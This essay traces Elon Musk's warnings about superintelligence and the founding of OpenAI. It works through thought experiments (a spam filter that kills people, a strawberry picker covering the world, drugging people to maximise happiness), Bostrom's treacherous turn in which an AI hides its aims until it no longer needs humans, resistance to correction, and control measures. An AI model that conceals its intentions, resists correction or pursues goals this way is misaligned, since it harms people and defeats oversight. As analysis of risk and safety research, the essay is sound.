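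$$a^* = \arg\min_{a \in A} S(a)$$

An ordinary filter can do only two things with a message, deliver it or put it in the junk folder. The formula contains nothing about human welfare, but this hardly matters, since the worst the filter can do is hide a job offer. Now suppose it acquires a larger set of actions, $B$, which includes everything in $A$ and also lets it take over computers, hire people or build weapons. Then

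$$\min_{a \in B} S(a) \le \min_{a \in A} S(a)$$

The best action in $B$ cannot leave more spam than the best action in $A$, because every action in $A$ is still available. By the filter's own measure, new powers never hurt and usually help. $B$ may include an action that leaves no spam because it leaves nobody alive to send any. The filter would rate that action above everything in $A$, where every action lets a few messages through.

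The weak point is the step from $A$ to $B$, which Musk explained only as "recursive self-improvement". A program that keeps getting better at sorting mail still only sorts mail. It becomes dangerous if its makers turn it into a planner, a system that models the world and searches through everything it could do to reduce spam. Nobody needs a planner to keep an inbox tidy, but people might well build general planners for more ambitious jobs, and the example is better read as a warning about those.

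Adding a second goal does not obviously solve the problem. If the makers also reward the program for every legitimate message it delivers, an empty world no longer scores well, but the program might then do best by opening billions of accounts and sending polite messages between them.

### Happiness and the pet Labrador

Musk gave a fuller account on *StarTalk*, a radio show presented by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, in an episode announced for Sunday 22 March 2015. Tyson interviewed him at SpaceX's headquarters in California and later discussed the interview in the studio with the engineer and television presenter Bill Nye and the comedian Chuck Nice. In the transcript of the episode, *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*, Musk recalls that as a student he had picked out five things likely to affect humanity most. He considered the internet, sustainable energy and the settlement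 of space definitely positive, but did not say the same of the other two, AI and the rewriting of human genes.

He then described a superintelligence that could repeatedly reprogram itself to be smarter, "24 hours a day on millions of computers", in the wording of Motherboard's *Elon Musk on Superintelligent Robots*. If that happened, he said, "that's all she wrote", and people would be like a pet Labrador if they were lucky. Tyson took this to mean that the machines would breed docile humans. Even the lucky outcome requires a machine that likes having people around. In 2018 Musk made a bleaker comparison, likening people to an anthill in the path of a road.

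Musk also specified that the self-improvement would be "non-logarithmic". Something that grows logarithmically keeps growing, but ever more slowly. His phrase therefore bears on recalcitrance, the disputed divisor in Bostrom's formula for the speed of takeoff. Write $I$ for intelligence, and suppose that the system supplies its own design effort, in proportion to $I$. If recalcitrance stays constant, then

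$$\frac{dI}{dt} = kI, \qquad I(t) = I_0 e^{kt}$$

and growth is exponential. But suppose each gain makes the next one harder, so that recalcitrance rises as $e^{I}$. Then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = kIe^{-I}$$

and after a while $I$ grows only about as fast as the logarithm of time, even though the system is still improving itself. So self-improvement alone does not produce an explosion. Musk put "non-logarithmic" into the condition of his sentence, which was careful of him, but he gave no reason to think the condition would hold.

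He added that the utility function of such a system was of "stupendous importance", using human happiness as his example. The machine might conclude that it should kill all unhappy people, then capture the rest and inject dopamine and serotonin, two chemicals that affect mood, directly into their brains. The injections closely follow Bostrom's example of the electrodes.

Whether the machine kills people depends on how its makers define the goal. If three people have happiness scores of 9, 6 and 3, the average is 6. Killing the least happy raises the average to 7.5, and killing the next raises it to 9. If the machine maximises the total instead, each death lowers the score, from 18 to 15 to 9, so it has a reason to keep everyone alive. It also has a reason to create as many drugged people as the planet can hold. Both definitions sound reasonable, and a programmer in a hurry might choose either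 without noticing the difference.

Nye doubted that any of this would matter much. He argued that somebody has to keep the power stations running and that people could unplug the machine. Someone else in the studio objected that it might not let them. Nye still thought the problem looked solvable, and Tyson largely agreed. Their objection is a good one against a system that reveals its intentions while it still depends on human labour, but Bostrom's treacherous turn is about a system that hides them until it no longer needs that labour. Whether a machine could hide its aims for so long was unknown in 2015, and nobody in the studio raised the question.

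### Strawberry fields

In 2017 Musk illustrated the danger to Maureen Dowd of *Vanity Fair* with the example of a self-improving AI whose job is picking strawberries. He said it would pick more and more of them and, because that was its only goal, would turn the whole world into strawberry fields.

The strawberry picker fits the broad definition of perverse instantiation, because its makers wanted fruit but did not want the machine to destroy their cities. Bostrom would probably classify it as infrastructure profusion, his term for a machine converting much of the world into equipment for its goal, as his paperclip maker does. The strawberry picker does the job its makers had in mind but never stops, whereas the spam filter removes the source of the problem instead of doing the intended job.

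The makers could ask for only a million strawberries, but Bostrom finds a similar limit on paperclips less safe than it sounds. A machine that maximises the probability of having met its target can never entirely rule out a counting error. It might go on building better sensors and recounting forever, since nothing in its goal discourages it from using more resources. He thinks an agent that accepts "good enough" might avoid this problem, but not reliably.

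All of Musk's examples, including the stock-portfolio scenario he gave American state governors that July, start from a single goal stated in advance. This makes them easy to remember, but it also invites the objection that a machine clever enough to conquer the world would understand what the farmer meant. Bostrom answers that it might understand fully and still have no reason to care, because its score depends on the instruction as written. The objection is stronger for systems that learn what people want from examples and corrections, since their makers do not have to put the whole goal into a formula, though such systems can still learn the wrong lesson from the examples.

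### No refuge on Mars

Isaacson also asked Musk whether people could escape from a hostile AI on SpaceX's ships. Geier reports that Musk thought the catastrophe would probably follow them. He had said much the same on CNBC in June.

At MIT in October 2014, Musk called a Mars colony insurance, and on Neil deGrasse Tyson's *StarTalk* he called it life insurance. A self-sustaining colony would help if an asteroid, a pandemic or a nuclear war destroyed civilisation on Earth, because none of those would reach Mars. It would offer less protection against AI, which could reach Mars and which Musk guessed at MIT was the biggest existential threat. He did not discuss this limit on either occasion, though he told Tyson that people had added new ways of destroying themselves to natural threats like the one that killed the dinosaurs.

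### The comment on Edge

In a comment on edge.org that November, since deleted, Musk put the risk of "something seriously dangerous" within five years, or ten at most. He was responding to "The Myth of AI", an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Dataconomy's *Tesla Motors and SpaceX CEO Elon Musk Expresses Concern* quotes Lanier as saying that Musk and Hawking thought these machines "must be stopped", though Musk had asked only for care and some oversight. Musk said he was "normally super pro technology" and had not raised the issue until recent months.

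IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* reports that Musk's spokespeople confirmed he had written the comment and said he had meant to email it privately to John Brockman, the founder of Edge. The comment is useful evidence of what he believed because he wasn't writing for the press. SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* prints the opening as "artificial general intelligence" where other copies have "artificial intelligence", but the meaning is the same because he adds that he does not mean narrow AI.

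Near the end of the comment, Musk credited the leading AI companies with "great steps to ensure safety". He wrote that they recognised the danger but believed they could shape and control digital superintelligences and keep bad ones from escaping into the internet. He added, "That remains to be seen." This is the argument he made at MIT with the magician and the pentagram, restated without the metaphor. It is fairer to the companies and clearer about what they might get wrong.

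Musk based his dates on the claim that progress was "close to exponential". Even if it was, predicting a date also requires knowing how much further AI has to advance. A quantity that doubles every year takes ten years to grow a thousandfold and twenty to grow a millionfold, and nobody in 2014 knew which factor, if either, separated DeepMind's Atari player from a dangerous machine. "Seriously dangerous" was also vague, and could mean anything from human extinction to a bad accident on the scale of the 2010 "flash crash", when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, partly because of automated trading.

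In the surveys that Bostrom reported, the median expert gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2022. Someone who accepted that figure and expected a fast takeoff could reasonably speak, as Musk did, of a risk within ten years. They could not have called disaster likely by then, and Musk did not quite say that either, since he wrote of "the risk".

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the best-known reply to such fears in March 2015. He said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. People might face that problem one day, but nobody had landed there yet, and he saw no productive way to work on it. Ng was right that it is hard to solve a problem whose details nobody knows, but his comparison is weaker on timing. A Martian population would grow slowly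 and in full view, so colonists would have decades to respond, while Musk feared a change that would not leave people that much time.

In *Elon Musk Predicted Artificial Intelligence Would Be 'Seriously Dangerous' by 2019*, Reese thought that AI like that in films was a century or more away. Musk's outer limit of November 2024, like his earlier one, passed without the catastrophe he feared. But by 2026, general-purpose AI could finish a day or more of skilled work unaided, and some leading researchers expected it to outdo the best human experts within a few years. Musk's dates therefore look too early, but by much less than Reese's estimate looks too late.

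## 2015: money for safety research and an unpublished letter on regulation

Less than three months after he told an MIT audience that AI research was "summoning the demon", Musk gave 10 million dollars for research on keeping AI beneficial. The money went to the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit founded in 2014. Its president was Max Tegmark, one of Hawking's co-authors on the Independent article, and its founders included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. That spring Musk also worked on an open letter asking the American government to regulate AI. The letter never appeared, and most people first learned of it when he sued OpenAI nine years later.

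### The Puerto Rico conference and the research letter

The institute invited AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers to San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. It admitted no journalists, and participants agreed not to share anyone's remarks without permission, so there is no public record of what Musk said there. The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists him as a speaker in a Sunday session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with Bostrom, Tallinn and the computer scientist Bart Selman. Yudkowsky and DeepMind's Shane Legg were on the panel. The session's questions included the likely outcomes of an intelligence explosion and whether anyone could contain or befriend the resulting AI.

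The conference's organisers also published a short open letter, which Galef (2015) announced on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The signatories recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", and added that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The list of signatories in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) includes Musk, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and all three founders of DeepMind. It also includes two doubters, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Dileep George of Vicarious.

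Believers and doubters could both sign the letter because it committed them to very little. It does not contain the words "superintelligence", "risk" or "safety", and its strongest warning is about "potential pitfalls". It makes no requests of governments. A longer document attached to it covered research on systems that would surpass people at most cognitive tasks, but people could sign the letter without expecting such systems soon.

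Musk announced his gift on 15 January and gave the letter as his reason. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He added that he agreed with them. He had expressed his concern in public since June 2014, so the letter cannot explain it, but it may explain when he gave the money. The letter also weakened the objection that nobody who built AI thought the subject worth studying. But the researchers had agreed that AI needed more research, not that it was the biggest existential threat.

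### What the gift paid for

CSER (2015) reported that most of the money would go to technical research on AI and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics. The institute planned to spend 6 million dollars of the money in a first round, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, added 1,186,000 dollars.

Nearly 300 teams applied. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* names 37 winners, who were to share about $7 million. Musk's remaining $4 million was to go to whichever areas proved most promising. The institute later put the total for the round at $6.5 million.

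A research centre on AI strategy and policy, led by Bostrom and shared between Oxford and Cambridge, was to receive 1.5 million dollars, more than a fifth of the planned sum. Musk had recommended Bostrom's book and was now helping to fund his work. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported a grant of only 49,310 dollars for a project studying when human-level AI might arrive. Together with a smaller grant from Oxford, it would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

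Several of the technical projects addressed problems that Musk had described only through stories about spam filters and demons. One, proposed by Owain Evans, concerned how a machine might infer people's goals from their choices when engineers cannot write those goals down. Existing methods assumed that people always choose the best means to their ends. If a commuter drives for 40 minutes because she does not know about a 30-minute route, a program that assumes she planned perfectly must infer that something about the longer road is worth ten minutes to her. If it drove the car, it would keep taking her that way. Evans wanted the program's model of the person to include procrastination, inconsistency and poor planning. This is hard because the same behaviour can come from unusual wishes or from mistakes in pursuing ordinary ones, so the program needs some independent information about the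 mistakes people make.

Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley, proposed an AI system that does what its human operator would have decided if the operator had been involved. He wanted to avoid the delay and expense of having a person approve every decision, but also the danger of a system that pursues a fixed goal alone, where an error in the goal can be disastrous. A spam filter built his way would not kill spammers, because it would predict that its operator would refuse. Christiano acknowledged that the system might predict wrongly and that some decisions would be too complicated for any operator to judge. In 2017 he co-wrote a paper on training AI from people's judgements of its behaviour, a method that companies later used for chatbots. It is not known how much the grant contributed to that work.

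Benja Fallenstein's project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded, included simple models of a "corrigible" agent. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, such an agent does not resist when its programmers correct its goals.

The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* also describes a project on machines that rewrite themselves. Such a machine might adopt a new version of itself only if it can prove that the new version is safe. Because the new version will also act on its own proofs, the old one must prove that whatever its successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same proof system, that system has to prove its own reliability. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent, sufficiently strong proof system can prove its own consistency, and an inconsistent system can prove any action safe, even an unsafe one. The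 researchers planned to program toy agents that used partial workarounds.

Researchers at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, also won a grant but thought that proofs were the wrong tool. They proposed machines that change themselves in very small, reversible steps and keep only the changes that experience supports. This avoids Gödel's problem but gives little protection against Bostrom's treacherous turn.

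Other grants dealt with existing or near-term AI. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University worked on systems that explain their decisions, and Michael Webb of Stanford studied AI's effect on the economy. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports a grant of 136,000 dollars for a study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control".

The grants brought ordinary university departments into a field that had consisted mainly of a few small non-profit institutes, although 7 million dollars over up to three years was a modest sum. The gift also funded research on control, Bostrom's main remedy, which Musk had left out of his public warnings in 2014.

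### Weapons and the Asilomar principles

On 28 July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh presented an open letter on autonomous weapons that Musk had signed. The letter defines these as weapons that "select and engage targets without human intervention" (Portside, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2015). Its example is an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet set criteria and kills them. The letter excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, because people choose their targets. It calls for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" (CSER, *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons*, 2015). Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign for such a ban, later counted 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from AI and robotics researchers.

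The letter on autonomous weapons is about who controls AI, not whether anyone can control it. A quadcopter that recognises a face and fires needs only narrow AI, not superintelligence, and it is dangerous because it does what its owner wants. Musk's signature may have reinforced some journalists' belief that killer robots were what he feared.

In August 2017 he signed a second letter on weapons with 115 other founders of robotics and AI companies, among them Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind. This letter did not concern superintelligence either. It was addressed to the countries in a United Nations convention on conventional weapons, whose expert talks on the subject had just been postponed. The founders asked broadly for ways to prevent an arms race and protect civilians, though newspapers reported that they had demanded a ban.

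The Future of Life Institute drew up the Asilomar principles in January 2017 at a conference in California, which CSER (2017) called a sequel to the one in Puerto Rico. The organisers kept only the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported. Musk and Hawking both endorsed them. Several match steps in Bostrom's argument. Under these, developers should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety, nobody should assume a fixed upper limit on what AI will be able to do, and systems that improve themselves rapidly need strict safety measures. The last principle reserves superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity "rather than one state or organization".

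These are statements of what ought to happen, with no regulator or penalty to enforce them, so a company could endorse them all without changing anything. None of the four public texts contained a call for government oversight of the people developing advanced AI, which Musk had suggested at MIT.

### The letter to the government

Musk was pursuing that privately. The main account of it is in *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), the lawsuit he filed in San Francisco on 29 February 2024 against Sam Altman, OpenAI and others. In 2015 Altman was president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups. On 25 February of that year he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and in early March he argued there for regulating it. Later in March he invited Musk to help draft an open letter to the American government. The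 two began writing it and approached influential people in the industry about signing.

In April Hassabis wrote to Musk that several people had told him about a letter to the President calling for regulation. Musk replied that regulation "may very well accelerate AI in the long term". He argued that without the public comfort that oversight provides, an AI might cause great harm and governments might then ban AI research.

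This argument differs from the demon comparison, which relied on the first failure being final. Here, people survive the disaster and impose a ban. Both arguments can be true if some AI accidents are small and others are not. Musk had a reason to choose the milder one, since he was writing to a man whose company would be regulated. It is also his best argument for persuading developers, because it appeals to their own interests.

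According to the complaint, Hassabis wrote to Musk and five days later announced the first meeting of an ethics board that Google had promised when it bought DeepMind. Musk offered SpaceX as the venue and joined the meeting, but concluded that the board was a façade meant to slow down regulation. That judgement comes from a litigant nine years later, and the complaint offers no evidence for it beyond his impression.

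Meanwhile, Altman was becoming more interested in building AI than in restraining it. On 25 May he told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should do it first. He proposed a laboratory that would "aggressively support all regulation". On 24 June he sent Musk a five-point plan for what became OpenAI, printed in The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk*. In the fifth point, on "the regulation letter", Altman proposed waiting until the laboratory was running, then releasing the letter himself and saying that the work had made him think about "what sort of constraints the world needs for safety". He was happy to leave Musk off the signatories, and suspected that more people would support the letter once it was out.

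Musk answered that night with three words, "Agree on all."

The email is better evidence than the complaint, because Altman wrote it at the time and later became Musk's opponent in court. It confirms that the letter existed, and Altman's last remark suggests that they had trouble finding people to sign. Musk's view of the delay is harder to judge, since he answered five proposals at once and may have cared mostly about the laboratory. Still, he agreed that the request for regulation should wait and that it could go out without the name of its best-known supporter. The delay also mattered because in March the letter would have come from two worried outsiders, but after the launch it would have come from the head of a company competing with the firms he wanted to regulate.

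The complaint states that the regulation letter came out on 28 October 2015 with more than eleven thousand signatures, including those of Musk, Hawking and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. This is almost certainly a mistake. The Future of Life Institute's web page for the research letter shows that date and 11,251 signatures, and Galef had announced that letter in January, two months before Altman and Musk began drafting theirs. No draft of the regulation letter seems to have become public.

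### What such a letter might have asked for

The best guide to the letter's likely contents is *Machine intelligence, part 2*, a blog post that Altman wrote just before he approached Musk, though nothing shows that Musk accepted all of Altman's views. Altman wanted every government to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. In the United States he wanted a new agency to do this, because the technology industry no longer trusted the existing ones. He noted that governments had already classified privately developed knowledge when it threatened many lives, citing SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers.

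The agency would first look for groups that were training or already using a powerful system. Companies working on such systems would periodically show it what the systems could do, without revealing how they did it. The agency would then impose safeguards. Beyond a certain checkpoint, developers might have to work on computers not connected to any network, get human approval for each round of a program's self-improvement, and submit parts of their code to outside reviewers. Altman also wanted public money for groups that complied, especially those doing safety research.

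Altman's oddest proposal was that the first superhuman system should have rules forbidding it to harm humanity, requiring it to detect any others under development but do nothing about them, and otherwise preventing it from having any effect on the world. He admitted that nobody knew how to implement any of this. Even if somebody did, a system that could only detect others would be of little use to whoever paid for it, and it would not stop a rival's system from being dangerous.

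A regulator would also have had trouble deciding where to put the checkpoint. In a footnote on timing, Altman gave figures for the brain of 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and an average of five firings a second. Multiplying them gives

$$10^{14} \times 5 = 5 \times 10^{14} \text{ signals per second}$$

The fastest supercomputer of 2015 performed about $3.4 \times 10^{16}$ operations a second, nearly seventy times the speed needed if imitating one signal took one operation. A signal may well take far more, so the estimate is very rough, but it suggests that inspectors could not have used computing power alone to tell how close anyone was. They would have had to judge the algorithms, which are much harder to see from outside.

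Altman expected the safeguards to stop only accidental errors, because "humans will always be the weak link". Musk had made the same complaint about the magician's pentagram, but Altman thought the safeguards were worth trying anyway. He proposed watching first and making rules afterwards, as Musk did when he spoke to the state governors in 2017.

### The meeting with Obama

Musk's 2024 complaint says that he met President Barack Obama in 2015, explained the dangers of AI and argued for regulation. It adds that Obama seemed to understand, "but regulation never came". A second lawsuit, which HackerNoon's *Musk* (2024) reprints, says only that he "reached out" to Obama.

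He repeated the story under oath in Oakland on 28 April 2026, as the first witness in the trial. According to a news report carried by the radio station Kastle FM, he described a one-on-one meeting at which he asked for no favours for his companies and "spent an hour" on the dangers of AI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* quotes him as saying, "I really just wanted to warn him about AI." OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether anyone except Musk had ever claimed the meeting was about AI safety.

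It is fair to question Musk's conversation with Obama, because every detailed account of it comes from Musk. But he did not invent it for the lawsuit. In September 2018, more than five years before he sued, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he had met Obama only to talk about AI and that Obama had listened. This makes the subject of the meeting fairly credible, but it does not show whether Musk asked for regulation. The complaint includes that request, but press reports of his testimony do not mention it. The jury's verdict for Altman in May 2026 did not settle this, since the trial was about OpenAI's change from a charity to a business.

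Obama's remarks suggest that he took the subject seriously but did not share Musk's alarm. In an interview with *Wired* in October 2016, he favoured light regulation while the technology was young. He joked about the danger from general AI, saying that somebody should stay close to the power cord, roughly what Bill Nye had said on *StarTalk*.

### The White House report of 2016

The administration set out its official view that month in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government. The report described an intelligence explosion that could leave people extinct or without control of their future, and noted that influential industry leaders had recently drawn attention to such fears. It named none of them, but the description fits Musk.

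They agreed with most private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that fear of superintelligence should have little influence on current policy. Their main reason was that the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the fear was justified. It should deal with the safety, security and privacy problems AI already caused, and pay for long-term research. Most of the public comments they had collected were against broad regulation of AI.

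This reasoning works well for research, which is useful in either case, but less well for Altman's list. Requiring developers to disconnect a self-improving program from every network, or to approve each of its improvements by hand, makes sense mainly if the program might become dangerous. The officials could have replied that no program in 2016 was near that point, so such rules would have had nothing to apply to. People still disagree about whether a government would have time to write the rules once a dangerous program was near. Bostrom thought a fast takeoff might give no warning, while the officials expected to have warning.

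They did recommend that agencies follow AI milestones abroad and that companies tell the government about their general progress, including any milestone they expected to reach soon. This resembles the first step in Altman's plan, except that companies could decline, and the firm closest to a breakthrough would have the strongest commercial reason to do so.

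## 2015 to 2017: OpenAI, Neuralink and Musk's own remedies

OpenAI, the non-profit laboratory that Altman and Musk had put ahead of their letter on regulation, opened on 11 December 2015 with the two of them as co-chairs. Its founders announced 1 billion dollars in funding commitments, a figure Musk had asked for because he thought 100 million would sound "hopeless" beside the budgets of Google and Facebook. He presented the laboratory as a protection against dangerous AI because he thought AI would be safer if a great many people had it, an idea that did not come from Bostrom. In June 2016 he also began to promote connecting AI to the human brain, which Bostrom had already argued against.

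### Why many AIs might be safer than one

Musk explained the plan to the journalist Steven Levy at the launch, in an interview that *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) quotes at length. He said some people preferred many AIs and others a small number, and "We think probably many is good." He also wanted AI to be an extension of individual people's wills. Levy asked whether this would help a Dr Evil. Musk called that an excellent question, and Altman replied that most people are good and together contain the bad ones. Altman expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He worried about a single AI vastly more powerful than any other, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr Evil got hold of it.

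According to a passage from Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, reproduced in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023), the founders had met over dinner and compared a few systems controlled by big corporations with many independent ones. They decided that the independent systems would check each other. Musk therefore wanted the laboratory to be open, so that many people could build on its source code.

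Their reasoning starts from Altman's belief that nobody can stop humanity from developing AI. If so, the worst outcome is that only one company, government or person has it. People with comparable AIs can restrain one another, and publishing the research keeps their AIs comparable. So a laboratory that wants to avoid the worst outcome should develop AI itself and give it away.

An invented example shows the appeal of spreading AI widely. Suppose 1,000 groups have equally powerful AIs and 10 of them want to do serious harm. The other 990 outnumber them 99 to 1, so the 10 can win only if attacking is about 99 times easier than defending. If there is only one AI, and a 1 per cent chance that its owner is malicious, there is a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that nobody can resist.

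The calculation assumes that every AI does what its owner wants. At MIT in October 2014, Musk had compared AI to a demon that its summoner cannot control. Fourteen months later he was proposing to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". He told Levy that this was the best defence against misuse, but his 2014 warning had been about losing control of AI.

### "Freemind"

Musk described the same plan in private emails, where he named DeepMind as the rival he had in mind. In November 2015 he told Altman that he wanted an independent charity devoted to "strong AI distributed widely to humanity". Field reports in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* that Musk suggested calling it "Freemind", which he considered the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He was prepared to take time away from SpaceX and Tesla. If he really believed that AI was potentially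 the biggest near-term existential threat, he wrote, "then action should follow belief". He would also have to admit publicly how involved he was, because he couldn't be "lukewarm about this".

This email is some of the best evidence that Musk meant what he said in public. He wrote it privately to an ally, years before they fell out, and in it he repeated the claim he had made at MIT about the biggest existential threat. The ring is a poor image for his plan to make AI widely available, because the heroes of Tolkien's novel destroy the ring instead of sharing its power.

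On 8 December Musk drafted the opening of the launch announcement. He wrote that OpenAI would spread AI as broadly as possible, as an extension of "all individual human wills", so that digital intelligence would evolve "toward the future desired by the sum of humanity". About an hour later Altman sent back a version that kept the individual wills but dropped the sum of humanity. The phrase he cut rests on a doubtful inference, because giving each person what they want does not always give people what they want collectively. For example, drivers who all set off at the quickest time help cause a traffic jam. Bostrom's race has the same structure, since each team would like a safe outcome but has a reason to cut corners.

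The founders never intended to release everything. In October Altman had proposed a safety board, starting with himself and Musk, as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he suggested bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity". Digital Trends quotes Musk as telling *Wired* that if a button could do bad things to the world, "you don't want to give it to everyone". Yet Altman told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, even though he expected its work to surpass human intelligence.

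Musk gave a more personal motive for founding OpenAI in court in April 2026. He testified that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had predicted an AI utopia in 2015 and called him a "specieist" for favouring people over future digital life. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, quotes Musk as telling the jury that this insult was the reason OpenAI existed.

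### Scott Alexander's objection

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, published the best-known reply to the plan six days after the launch. He begins with an alternative history in which some wealthy and clever people in 1920 fear that the first country with an atomic bomb will rule the world. They discover a design that uses Model T parts and no uranium, but a bomb built slightly wrong will blow up a whole hemisphere. They mail the instructions to every household so that no country can have a monopoly, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

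The story assumes that a badly built AI would kill everyone. Alexander needs to prove this, and the rest of his essay tries to. He imagines two developers. Dr Good will test an AI for as long as it takes to be confident that it is safe, while Dr Amoral only wants to finish. Building an AI without testing it is faster, so Dr Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped that the race would not be fair, because the best researchers would understand the danger and join Dr Good.

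Openness removes the lead that a careful developer could use for testing. Suppose Dr Good is two years ahead of Dr Amoral and needs one year for testing. If the work stays secret, Dr Good has a safe AI a year before Dr Amoral has any AI at all. If Dr Good publishes before testing, Dr Amoral can switch on a copy the same day, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace for everyone.

This would not matter much if AI improved slowly, because Dr Amoral's copy would be one of many similar systems and people could correct its faults as they appeared. Alexander fears a "hard takeoff", in which an AI is as clever as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and started building a ring around the sun. In that case, giving everyone an AI would be pointless, because people would lose control of every AI almost as soon as the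 first useful one appeared.

His evidence for a hard takeoff is mixed. He points out that evolution took twenty million years to get from cows with horns to hominids with spears, but the step from spears to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands. Yet people fifty thousand years ago had brains much like ours, and their descendants built the bomb by accumulating knowledge. The example shows that a small difference between brains can lead to a huge difference in power, but not that a mind can improve itself quickly. His better argument is that human brains are limited by the size of the birth canal, among other things, and computers are not, so a programmer with the right basic design might reach superintelligence just by making it bigger. Researchers did later make systems much more capable by making them bigger, but each increase took time and a great deal of money.

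Alexander also objects to the word "use". Levy, Musk and Altman had all talked about who would use a superintelligence, as if it were an ordinary appliance. Alexander thinks that if Dr Evil managed to use one, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because any human control would be more than anyone has a right to expect. Google Maps occasionally directs people off a cliff, and Google can correct it, but a system cleverer than its makers might not accept correction. Its makers would have to find the faults while it was still only as intelligent as a cow, and publishing the research takes away the time they need to do that.

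He then considers the harms that openness is supposed to prevent. Microsoft once seemed likely to dominate computing, but competitors overtook it. Unequal access to the best AI would be unfair, but much less bad than extinction. If a company became powerful enough to threaten the government, the government would step in, unless the company's AI grew too fast for officials to react. That would be a hard takeoff, the situation in which openness is most dangerous.

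This dilemma is clever but has gaps. A takeoff lasting a year or two might be too fast for a government to respond to, yet slow enough for rivals with the published code to catch up. Alexander also treats the government mostly as a referee, although it could monopolise AI itself. But his argument from Musk's own tweet about nuclear weapons is hard to answer. If AI may be more dangerous than nukes, Alexander writes, it "probably shouldn't be open source any more than nukes should".

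Alexander was puzzled that people who had read Bostrom would support the plan, and guessed that it was "an act of desperation", a gamble to get ahead of careless competitors. The Future of Life Institute, which was then distributing Musk's ten million dollars for safety research, republished Alexander's essay on its website.

### Musk's "Yup"

On 2 January 2016, a correspondent whose name remains secret emailed Musk a link to Alexander's essay and asked for his counter-arguments. The correspondent congratulated Musk on landing a Falcon 9 rocket and warned him that open source was not "some sort of panacea" for safety. Musk forwarded the email to Altman, to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, and to Ilya Sutskever, its research director.

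Sutskever replied 48 minutes later. He accurately summarised the objection that if there is a hard takeoff, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. He did not dispute it, and wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, and perhaps the medium term, "for recruitment purposes".

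Musk answered five minutes later with one word, "Yup".

OpenAI (2024) published the exchange after Musk sued, as evidence that he knew the mission did not require the company to give away AGI. The emails support OpenAI on this narrow point. The main text of its post quotes Sutskever on not sharing the science but omits his remark about recruitment. Musk's one-word reply, sent within five minutes, is weak evidence of a considered opinion, but it fits the bylaws that Altman had proposed, and Musk agreed to something similar again that March. Brockman showed him draft answers for a *Wired* fact-checker, which explained that OpenAI would give away its research for now but might later hold back dangerous technology. Musk replied, "Sounds good."

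Sutskever's plan also undermines the argument Musk had made to Levy. A balance of power requires many people to have comparable AI when AI becomes able to dominate the world, which is when Sutskever proposed to stop sharing the science. The public would still receive benefits, but using a company's AI does not give a customer power comparable to the company's. Neither man mentioned this problem in the exchange.

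### Bostrom on openness

Bostrom soon wrote a paper on the dispute, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. It was already circulating in August 2016, when *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) noted that AI safety researchers disagreed about openness. The version published in 2017 distinguishes the control problem, getting AI to do what its designers intend, from the political problem, getting the people who have it to use it for the common good. Bostrom quotes Musk's remark about empowering people and accepts that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI, but he worries most about how openness affects the control problem.

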